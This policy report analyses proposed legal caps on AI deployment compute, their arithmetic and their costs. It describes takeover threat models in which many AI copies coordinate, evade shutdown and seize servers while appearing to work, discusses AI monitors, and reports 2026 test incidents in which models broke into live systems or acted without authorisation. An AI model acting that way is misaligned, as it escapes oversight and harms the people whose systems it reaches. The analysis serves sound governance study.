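# Limits on AI deployment compute: the risk reductions claimed and the economic costs

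## What a limit on deployment compute is and who has proposed one

A limit on deployment compute, or serving limit, is a legal cap on the computing power used to run trained artificial intelligence (AI) models. Deployment compute, which engineers also call inference or serving compute, covers models that serve customers and models used inside the company that built them. A limit can apply to the level, rate or growth of this compute. The more familiar training-only limit restricts the compute used to create or improve a model, but not the compute used to run permitted models.

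Advocates of a limit on deployment compute expect it to hold down the number of autonomous AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own), slow the automation of work, preserve human influence over the economy and the state, and limit misuse at scale. They also expect it to keep a growing stock of chips from undermining any limit on training. Critics say it would cost far more than a limit on training alone and would often fail to address the danger.

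### Training, running and the units of compute

A large language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, a developer has the network predict each next fragment of an enormous amount of text, and adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. This can take months on thousands of closely connected chips. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further using worked examples, human ratings and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards successful attempts. Inference is the use of the finished network, with its weights fixed, to compute an output piece by piece from an input. Training ends, but every request to the model uses additional compute, so deployment compute grows with use.

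Training and deployment overlap in practice. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, because the model has to produce attempts that can then be graded. Developers also train new models on the outputs of old ones, and they can use a finished model to do research on its successor. A law that caps only training or only deployment therefore needs a rule for how to count the compute used in these cases.

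The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Limits on training usually cap total FLOP, because a training run ends. Serving a model to users has no set end, so a limit on it would more naturally cap FLOP/s.

Chips also differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. An H100 costs about $40,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* compares chips by their rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100. At that speed, a thousand H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP in just under six days, though real workloads reach only part of the rated speed. The unit fits training somewhat better than serving. Dean's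 *Compute Forecast* (2025) calls processing performance most directly relevant to training and a strong proxy for inference. Serving speed also depends on how quickly a chip moves data out of memory, which a count of arithmetic operations leaves out.

### A speed limit for each system

The compute that serves models at any moment is the product of three quantities:

D = K × s × u

Here K is the rated speed of the whole chip stock in FLOP/s, s is the share of the stock that serves models, and u is the fraction of rated speed that the chips reach in practice. A government can cap K, limit its annual growth, or drive it towards zero by banning the chips. It can also cap the speed of each AI system without limiting total compute or the number of systems.

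Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, proposed such a per-system cap in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025). Countries that host AI systems would limit the total compute behind any model output to 10^27 FLOP and the speed of any system to 10^20 FLOP/s. Training and deployment above either limit would be illegal until an international agreement lifted the cap.

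The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* count toward an output's compute every computation whose result could have changed that output: the inference itself, the training run, fine-tuning, data preparation, and the training of any larger model that supplied synthetic text. The count stops where a human has significantly changed the input. The inference rate is the compute used for the next output divided by the time between outputs.

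Under this rule, even the 10^27 FLOP cap partly limits deployment. Aguirre's worked example applies the cap to training runs, but the main proposal applies it to all the compute used to produce an output. A system running at the full 10^20 FLOP/s would use another 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, unless human input reset the count.

Aguirre chose the cap of 10^27 FLOP on total computation as a figure larger than any AI system had used in training up to that time, but gives no separate argument in the chapter or appendixes for the rate cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. Aguirre justifies both caps on the grounds that computation is a "very imperfect" proxy for capability and risk, but authorities can measure and verify it, so it can serve as a hard backstop. The rate cap may follow from the total. Aguirre would also require companies to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, and each cap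 is a hundred times the matching reporting threshold. In both pairs, the total equals about four months of computing at the given rate.

A footnote equates 10^18 FLOP/s with roughly 1,000 H100s doing inference, so the cap is about 100,000 H100s. Using Epoch AI's 8-bit rating for the H100, it would be closer to 50,000.

Either way, the cap limits the size of one connected system but not a country's total use of AI. A company could run many separate systems just below the cap, because conversations that do not influence one another have separate causal histories. (The appendixes complicate this by approximating a model's rate as the speed of the whole cluster that serves it, which would count unrelated users together.) Aguirre thinks the two caps would probably prevent runaway superintelligence, meaning an uncontrolled rise to AI far beyond human ability. He concedes in the same chapter that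 compute limits are unlikely to stop human-level AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limits are quite low.

Enforcement would rely on the chips. A remote "governor" would license one batch of computation at a time and could switch a model off by withholding the next licence. An international agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved.

### A cap on growth, with permits

A ceiling on the chip stock limits total compute but lets owners decide how large a system to run. A fixed ceiling would freeze K, while the ceiling in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) rises every year. In this scenario, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Daniel Kokotajlo and three colleagues, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

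In the scenario, the participating countries confine AI-run industry to monitored special economic zones and limit growth in the total production of robots and compute to fourfold a year. The US cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes governments auctioning permits for the new capacity and paying the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. Demand exceeds supply by so much that a permit for a single robot costs roughly $200,000. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan mainly regulates AI chips. Consumer hardware such as phones and laptops might be capped, but only if production were heading for about twice its current level.

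Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, give a different growth figure: nations cap growth at "one doubling per year" by trading compute permits. The fourfold figure refers to robots and chips, whereas the doubling appears to refer to the economy, since they also put output growth at about 85% a year by 2032–33, just short of a doubling. On this reading, governments ration machines to hold economic growth to one doubling a year.

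The distinction matters because over five years a fourfold annual cap allows the stock to reach 1,024 times its starting size, and a twofold cap only 32 times. It matters less whether the fourfold limit applies to annual production, as the scenario words it, or to the stock, because both rise at the same rate under steady growth. The plan has also changed since its release. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* notes corrections and updates as late as 23 September 2026, so figures from different versions may not match.

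Fourfold growth is generous by recent standards. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around four times a year in 2024 and 2025. Before co-writing Plan A, Dean forecast 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by December 2027, and the scenario's 2032 cap for the United States alone is fifty times that. The cap still limits computing capacity in the scenario, presumably because AI-run factories could by then multiply chips and robots faster than any industry has so far.

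Such a cap is also independent of a speed limit per system. Five billion H100-equivalents provide about 10^25 FLOP/s, enough to run about 100,000 systems, each at Aguirre's maximum. A country could comply with Plan A while one of its companies broke Aguirre's limit, or the other way round.

Permits fix the quantity of compute and let the market set the price, while a tax fixes the surcharge and lets the quantity vary. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a surcharge on inference at the point of sale, which would discourage use without capping it. Not all permit schemes for AI are motivated by fear of catastrophe. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, argue for one on the grounds of efficiency, environmental harm and the exclusion of academics and smaller companies.

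The policy analyst Séb Krier objects to Plan A's version of the limit on political as well as economic grounds. He says it puts an elite in charge of research and creates "state-administered scarcity rents", meaning income that exists only because the state keeps capacity scarce. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the plan proposes no central planner and that its deal would spread power over more companies and countries.

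### Removing the chips, or watching them

The most far-reaching proposal is to eliminate advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. The AI researcher David Krueger called for an international commitment to do this in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (April 2026). The supply chain depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces, with lenses from the German company Zeiss. Under Krueger's proposal, governments would compensate the companies they shut down and buy back unaccounted-for chips, perhaps at a large mark-up.

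Krueger argues for going this far partly to protect liberty. If the chips remain and dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build, governments will gradually turn to mass surveillance to find whoever is building it. If the industry were dismantled, they might need to watch its former specialists, a much smaller group. Krueger adds that consumers who gave up a decade of progress in AI hardware would lose little apart from AI itself. But losing AI is nearly all of the harm to consumers from a serving limit, because setting K close to zero would end most deployment along with training.

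The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, would keep the chips and supervise them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would start at a thousandth of Aguirre's total, below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they would allow developers to train stronger models under the same cap.

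Existing AI services could continue, but nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors inside these facilities would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Sixteen H100s running continuously at their full 8-bit rating would need about a year to reach the training limit of 10^24 FLOP, so the owner of a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would struggle to break the training ban.

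Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that limits only training, because controls on inference "would require more invasive measures". But they say governments must control inference too once someone has trained a model that could cause catastrophe merely by running, or one that can automate much of AI development. The case for a training-only treaty therefore weakens the longer governments take to sign one.

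MIRI's team also considered the risk, raised by advocates of dismantling, that a country that kept its chips could abandon the treaty and race for superintelligence before others could respond. A country without chips or factories might need a decade or more to build them. The team accepted the shorter warning time to preserve the safe use of existing models, and relied on inspection and enforcement to compensate.

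Besides restricting training, the treaty would in effect limit deployment in countries that refuse to join. In a follow-up post, MIRI's governance team explains that members would gather their chips into supervised clusters, which they could use for socially beneficial applications. Non-members would get neither chips nor access, and could not run existing high-end models at a competitive cost.

### Which proposals limit serving

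| Proposal | Type of limit | Main terms | Effect on running permitted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Future Human (Aguirre) | Speed limit per system | 10^27 FLOP in total; 10^20 FLOP/s | Caps each system, leaves their number free |
| AI Futures Project (Plan A) | Cap on yearly growth, with permits | Fourfold growth a year; US cap in 2032 of 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots | Caps the total, which rises each year |
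| Krueger | Ban on the hardware | No advanced AI chips or factories for them | Ends most of it |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Training limit with chip monitoring | No training above 10^24 FLOP; at most 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | Watches it, sets no cap for members |

Plan A's permits cover chips whatever their use, so its cap does not single out serving. In effect it still limits serving, because separate rules restrict capabilities research (the work that makes AI more capable), which leaves most new chips for other purposes. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, by one of the plan's authors, raises the possibility of a variant that would restrain capabilities mainly through the amount of compute, and suggests that this would be easier to enforce. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a later proposal by two of the plan's authors, would instead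 favor serving. It would cap the compute that companies spend on capabilities research and shift it to uses such as serving customers.

MIRI's draft is the natural baseline for judging a limit on running permitted models, since it already combines a strict training ban with inspection of every large cluster. The questions are how much further such a limit would reduce the risk of catastrophe if governments added it to those measures, and what people would lose that they would have kept under the training ban alone.

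## How deployment compute sets the number of AI agents

Under a training ban alone, companies could still run as many copies of a permitted model as their chips allow. A copy is one running instance of a model, working on its own stream of tasks. Advocates of a serving limit worry that a large enough population of capable agents might out-produce people, or even overpower them, without any single agent being smarter than a human expert. A serving limit restricts the number of copies, but the caps in the main proposals still allow very large populations.

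### Counting the copies

Language models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. To produce one token, a model performs roughly two FLOP for each weight it uses, and many large models use only some of their weights for any given token. The number of copies that can run at once is therefore

N = (C × u) / (f × r)

The numerator is the deployment compute D from the previous section, where C is the rated speed of the serving chips (K × s) and u is their utilisation. The denominator is the compute that one copy uses, which is f FLOP per token times r tokens per second.

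Suppose a country has 10 million H100-equivalents for running AI models. Each is rated at 10^15 FLOP/s, which is about the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic and half its 8-bit rating. Together they are rated at 10^22 FLOP/s, and at 30% utilisation they deliver 3 × 10^21. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP to generate each one, so a copy generating 50 tokens a second uses 10^13 FLOP/s. The chips could therefore run 300 million copies at once.

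These inputs are plausible but generous. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates utilisation at 5% to 30% and GPT-5's compute use at 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. At the least favourable values, 5% and 600 billion, the same chips would run about 17 million copies.

The formula also gives the number of copies each of the two main proposals would allow. Aguirre's speed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to the computation a system actually performs, so utilisation does not affect the count, and the cap allows 10 million copies of the example model. All 10 million could share results and coordinate as one system without breaking the rule. If inspectors counted the cluster's rated speed instead, the cap would allow 3 million. Plan A's 2032 cap for the United States, 5 billion H100-equivalents, allows 150 billion copies if every chip runs them, or about 18 for each person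 alive. Companies may well be running much larger models by 2032, which would reduce the count, but each copy would need 18 times as much compute to bring it down to one per person.

### What the formula leaves out

For each token, a chip must do arithmetic and also fetch the model's weights from memory, along with a record of what that copy of the model has read and written so far. Copies in the same batch can share the weights, but each needs its own record, which grows with the length of its context. When contexts are long, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and the memory may fill up before the chips' arithmetic capacity is fully used.

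Agents that work for hours have long contexts. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long, multi-turn agent sessions have grown rapidly since November 2025 and now dominate traffic on production systems. A count based on FLOP/s alone therefore overstates how many agents a given stock of chips can run.

Epoch AI's newer estimate starts from memory instead. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated how many Nvidia GB300 chips could be supplied by the high-bandwidth memory projected to ship from 2025 to 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. The result is 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents using today's most capable models, according to the abstract in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion.

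The formula gives 3 billion copies on the 100 million H100-equivalents that Dean forecast for the end of 2027. That is within a factor of two of the DeepSeek figure but at least 17 times the estimate for frontier models. Memory limits and frontier models' larger size probably explain most of the gap, although the two hardware totals may also differ.

Memory also makes a cap harder to word. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while their 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold. Capacity per rated FLOP/s thus rose by nearly 80% in a year, and a cap written in FLOP/s would have missed that part of the growth. Regulators could use a broader measure, such as the index in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), which also includes memory and communication between chips, but it would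 be harder to verify than a count of chips.

The formula also gives only the number of copies that the hardware could support, not the number that customers would pay to run. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' annual revenue kept growing fivefold each year, as it has recently, it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If demand falls that far short, a cap set near the hardware's full capacity would not restrict deployment.

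### How a fixed cap loosens

The number of copies can grow under a fixed cap on FLOP/s because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If efficiency tripled each year, f would fall by two-thirds annually for a model of given ability, and the number of copies that could run under the cap would triple. After five years, it would have grown 243-fold.

| Limit, held fixed | Copies at first | Copies after five years |
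|---|---|---|
| 10 million H100-equivalents | 300 million | 73 billion |
| Keep the Future Human's speed cap, per system | 10 million | 2.4 billion |
| Plan A's 2032 cap for the United States | 150 billion | 36 trillion |

With efficiency tripling every year, a government would have to cut the cap by two-thirds annually to keep the number of AI agents constant. Plan A instead lets the cap rise up to fourfold a year, so the number of possible copies would grow up to twelvefold. Companies could use the efficiency gains to run more capable copies rather than more of them, but the total amount of AI work done under the cap would still grow.

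The best evidence on the actual rate comes from prices, which have fallen much faster than threefold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions in early 2025 at about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for a 725th of the cost. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, by a factor of 75 a year, and the decline slows to a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. Using a different dataset, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year.

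Falling prices, however, overstate how many more copies can run under a cap. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper, when competition reduces profit margins and when investors subsidise users, none of which lets a fixed number of FLOP/s run more copies. Efficiency could therefore triple each year while prices fall much faster.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a slower decline using a quality-adjusted price index of 3,208 models. Prices fell by 0.73 log points a year over 2025 and 2026, or roughly half each year. The result is sensitive to the choice of tests. Excluding those whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the annual rate by 0.49 log points. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer reasoning models use more tokens per task, which cancelled the fall in the price per token.

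The two results can both be true. Customers satisfied with last year's capabilities can now buy them for a fraction of the price, while customers who keep moving to the newest models spend the savings on longer reasoning. If everyone kept moving to the newest models, a fixed cap would allow about as many tasks as before, each done better. But an operator who wanted as many agents as possible could legally run older or smaller models, and the number of agents it could run under the cap would grow almost as fast as efficiency improved.

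### Fewer copies that think longer

Reasoning models are an example of inference scaling, which means getting better results from a model by spending more compute each time it is used. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, calculates how this reduces the number of copies a developer can run. In the past, a developer who had finished training a model could use the same chips to run a vast number of copies. If a new model needs 100 times as much inference per task to reach its level of ability, those chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Ord notes that one could also describe this as the same number of copies working 100 times more slowly, since the total work done each day is the same.

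In the example above, the chips that ran 300 million ordinary copies would then run 3 million copies that each use 100 times as much compute. So a cap on deployment compute limits the number of agents multiplied by the compute each one uses, and operators choose the mix. They could use most of their chips for agents that do routine work with little compute and reserve a few chips for very hard problems.

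Inference scaling also weakens the feedback that would otherwise increase the number of copies. If the first human-level systems cost much less to run than human workers, their owners could deploy them at once and spend the profits on chips to run more. Ord points out that each tenfold increase in inference may raise running costs by up to ten times, so the first human-level systems might cost more than the workers they could replace. Governments would then have some time to study them before they spread. The delay could be short if prices keep falling as Roodman and Bye measured. Even at the average rate of decline, a system that cost ten times a human wage when it appeared would cost less than that wage within a year.

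A cap on deployment compute reduces the number of copies of a model that operators can run, but it doesn't make each copy less capable if that capability comes from training. The cap is more restrictive when capability depends on long reasoning, because operators must then choose between running many copies and running very capable ones.

### From numbers to danger

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems no more capable than skilled humans could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. His essay on the blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, predates most of these estimates. Earlier writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had mostly imagined an AI far more intelligent than any human, able to invent new weapons or manipulate people at will.

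Training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculated that whoever trained the first human-level AI, in about 2036, could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. That would be more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and could research ways to run more copies per chip, which might raise their number into the billions.

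Karnofsky then assumes, without arguing for it in this essay, that the copies share the aim of overthrowing humanity and coordinate to achieve it. People could switch off the servers, so the copies would first need somewhere safe from shutdown. They might recruit or threaten human allies who rent property for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do its work. From there they could develop weapons, build robots and break into computer systems. Karnofsky expects that having AI spread across many companies and governments would not help, because if the systems side with one another, what matters is their total strength compared with that of humans.

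Some serving limits could increase the risk from a rogue AI. Karnofsky thinks a world that had created few AI systems could be "even more dangerous" in many ways, since a single rogue AI could copy itself many times and face little competition for server space. A cap on the chip stock avoids this problem because it limits the space available to every system, including a rogue one. But a cap only on the use of existing chips would leave idle capacity that a rogue AI could fill.

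Later estimates use real models instead of Karnofsky's hypothetical system. *Counting AGIs* (2024) cites a calculation that about 300,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 could run in parallel, each writing 10 words a second. In its estimate of OpenAI's potential workforce, Epoch AI tried to convert computing power into an equivalent number of human workers.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough compute in 2025 to run about 7 million digital workers on tasks that its models could already do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate combines two methods. Both start from reports that suggested OpenAI had around 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models. Together with figures on the number of messages users sent, this implied that GPT-5 could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day. The first method assumes that a person thinks through roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour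 day, which gives 80 million workers. But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. The second method therefore uses the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 typically needed for software tasks that take a human an hour, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

A copy running day and night at 50 tokens a second produces 4.3 million tokens a day. That is equivalent to 18 people by the thinking-speed method, but about one-half to five people by the software-task method. Even with a precise count of copies, the size of the workforce would therefore be uncertain by a factor of more than 30.

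Fewer agents can do the same work if they run faster. Dean expected a leading company to be able to run about 1 million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a model will be able to run millions of instances of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. Li and Bye's 33 to 171 million agents, working without nights or weekends off, would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. That is about the population Karnofsky described, arriving nearly a decade sooner, though Li and Bye count new chips worldwide rather than one developer's.

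How much such a population could achieve is less clear. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman points out that doubling a country's workforce roughly doubles its output once investment catches up. Doubling the world's computing power has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling, because computers could do few of the economy's tasks. Shulman expects this to rise to a full doubling or more as AI learns to do the rest. If so, a country whose AI workforce grew fastest could out-produce its rivals many times over and perhaps gain military dominance.

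In a July 2026 report, Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may depend on how well they can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. A million copies of one model might also tend to try the same ideas and make the same mistakes. But few people do this work today. Epoch AI puts the total staff of the leading AI companies at about 10,000, so 7 million digital workers could transform AI research even though they would be a tiny addition to the world economy.

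The assumption of shared aims is harder to assess. All copies of a model have the same weights, so a harmful tendency in one is probably in all of them. Kokotajlo told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that if a handful of companies each run a million copies of one to three models, about ten minds "get to decide almost everything". But a shared tendency is not enough for copies to carry out a joint plan. They work for different customers on different instructions, and to act together they would need a way to recognise one another and communicate unnoticed. A serving limit reduces how much the copies could do if their aims turned out to be bad, but does not make those aims safer.

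The caps now under discussion are very loose for that purpose. Plan A's cap would allow hundreds of times the population that worried Karnofsky, and Aguirre's does not limit the number of systems. To hold a country to 1 million copies of the example model, its government would have to cap the country's serving chips at about 33,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a fifteenth of what OpenAI alone had for serving in 2025. Only something close to Krueger's plan to dismantle the industry would be that strict.

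### The 2026 test incidents

A very small number of agents can also do harm. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the live systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find secret information hidden on another machine in a fictional network. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing company had left the connection open. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. They involved only six of those runs and three models, TechSpot reported.

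By September the number of incidents had risen to four. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and carrying on with the task. It found no attempt to conceal their actions. As is standard in such tests, the models were running without the cyber safeguards of the public versions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

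No proposed limit on deployment compute would have prevented these break-ins. Six runs need so little compute that they would still be possible if deployment were capped at a thousandth of today's level. The break-ins happened because the models were skilled at hacking, had a live connection and used poor judgement, and because safeguards were missing. They show that the number of copies is a poor guide to some risks, especially those that depend on what a single agent can do and reach. This is consistent with Karnofsky's argument that large numbers would be enough for a catastrophe, since he never claimed that they were necessary for harm.

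Advocates of a limit can reply that the amount of such harm depends on the number of copies running. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If 300 million copies each did one comparable task a day and failed at that rate, there would be about 13,000 break-ins daily, against about 130 with 3 million copies. The rate would not carry over to ordinary use, since these were hacking exercises without the usual safeguards. But if failures were independent, a hundredth of the copies would still cause a hundredth of the incidents. The weakness of this reply is that correcting the network settings or restoring the safeguards could lower the rate for every copy without taking any out of service.

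The number of agents also affects how well people can supervise them. Anthropic could review 141,006 runs after the fact, but people could not read everything that a large population of agents produces. At the thinking speed Epoch AI assumes, keeping up with GPT-5's estimated 19 trillion tokens a day would take 80 million people working full time. Companies can check samples or have other AI models read the output. A serving limit would hold down the volume, so human reviewers could see a larger share of it, but the limit would have to be extremely tight for them to review it thoroughly. Under a looser limit, AI monitors would still do most of the checking. These monitors also run on deployment compute, so they would leave less of it for the agents unless the law exempted them from the limit.

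## How growing deployment compute weakens a limit on training

A limit on training is harder to maintain when the compute for running models keeps growing. Developers can spend more compute on each answer, which brings a small model's results closer to those of a larger one. They can also use the outputs of existing models to train stronger ones. If an agreement to restrain AI breaks down, they can switch chips from serving customers to research.

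### More compute for each answer

Several governments have used training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10^26. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that such thresholds assume capability comes mainly from the scale of training, and that reasoning models undermine this assumption.

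Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for how far inference can substitute for training: ten times more inference on a task helps about as much as 10^0.7, or five, times more training compute. If T is the compute used in training and m is the multiple of the usual inference, then

effective training compute = T × m^0.7

MIRI's draft treaty would cap training at 10^24 FLOP. With 10,000 times the usual inference compute, a model trained at that limit would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Ord rounds this to 10^27 in his own example. The studies behind the rule give exponents from 0.5 to 1, so the true figure could lie between 10^26 and 10^28.

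This is feasible for a single question. If the example model from the previous section normally writes 1,000 tokens per answer, 10,000 times as much inference takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 at 30% utilisation could do that in just under two hours, ignoring memory limits. The 16 H100s that anyone could keep unmonitored under MIRI's treaty could produce about 200 such answers a day. A serving limit would reduce the number of questions that could get this much inference, but even a severe limit would leave enough compute for the few that matter most. Ord expects the threat to appear first when someone uses a very large multiple of the usual inference on a small number of important tasks.

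Inference scaling helps most in mathematics and programming, where a model can check its solutions, and on problems that take people a long time. Many techniques reach a plateau where more compute stops helping, and raising the plateau takes research. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, although o3 was also better trained.

Ord was writing in early 2025, when larger training runs had reportedly begun to disappoint. The trade-off does not depend on those disappointing results. Zhu's findings on tokens per task suggest that heavy inference had become normal by 2026. Because prices have fallen steeply, results that need a lot of inference at first can also soon become cheap. A strict training ban would prevent some further price falls, since past falls came partly from newly trained models.

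Regulators could count inference compute toward the threshold, but a model's legality would then depend on how it was used, which is harder to police than its training history. Ord suggests keeping the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning. This would narrow the loophole without limiting inference.

### Model outputs as training data

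Compute spent on running a model can also improve the next one. A developer can have a reasoning model attempt thousands of proofs or programs, then train a new model on the correct ones. In fields without clear right answers, the model could draft and revise many essays, and the developer could train on only the best.

Repeating the process might produce much larger gains. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It began as an untrained network. A search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look several moves ahead, which produced better moves than the network did alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search chose, and ran the search again with the improved network.

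After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. After 40 days its rating was 5,185, when the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Even without search, the final network scored 3,055, about the level of a human professional, because it had learned from what the search found during training.

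Ord thinks language models might improve in the same way, with long reasoning in place of the search. But they might plateau early, or need a larger network at each round. Good play in Go is also easy to reward because each game has a definite winner, while most work has no such clear measure of success.

The chips that serve customers could generate a lot of this material. According to Caputo, leading models train on around 15 trillion tokens, and one estimate puts the world's stock of text at about 300 trillion. OpenAI's serving chips could generate a full training set within a day at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025, 19 trillion tokens a day. At a hundredth of that capacity, it would take less than three months, so a limit on serving would have to be extremely tight to prevent developers from generating training data this way.

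A law would do more if it counted the inference that produced training data towards the training limit, as Aguirre's rule does. That inference is harder to count when one company trains on another's outputs (distillation), because an ordinary customer can collect those outputs. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo names distillation as one way Chinese developers learn from American models. Larsen's list of open problems for *Plan A*, from the same month, includes finding better ways to bound what a developer can gain from distillation.

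### The compute overhang

A compute overhang is a stock of chips that builds up during a restriction and would speed up AI progress if the restriction ended. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that Plan A would create an enormous overhang. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the new chips to dry wood stacked inside a city's walls with a fire at the gates.

Plan A is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, which is rapid progress driven by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. The deal would hold back software progress from about 2030 while the chip stock kept growing. Under the growth rates Davidson takes from the plan's supplement, compute would increase about fivefold a year for three years, making it roughly 100 times larger by the start of 2033. One more year at that rate and six slower years would multiply it by roughly 100 again by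 2040.

Davidson also uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If R is the ratio of the new chip stock to the old one, then

speed-up = 5^(log10 R)

A 100-fold rise is two tenfold steps, so the explosion runs 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. A 10,000-fold rise is four steps, so it runs 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, or about 600, times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

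The result depends heavily on the factor of five. In the notes on *Plan A*, Larsen's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make the explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The table applies that range to increases in compute and also includes a factor of two for readers who think chips matter less.

| Speed-up per tenfold rise | After 100-fold growth | A year shrinks to | After 10,000-fold growth | A year shrinks to |
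|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 months | 16 | 23 days |
| 3.5 | 12 | 30 days | 150 | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 25 | 15 days | 625 | 14 hours |
| 6 | 36 | 10 days | 1,296 | 7 hours |
| 8 | 64 | 6 days | 4,096 | 2 hours |

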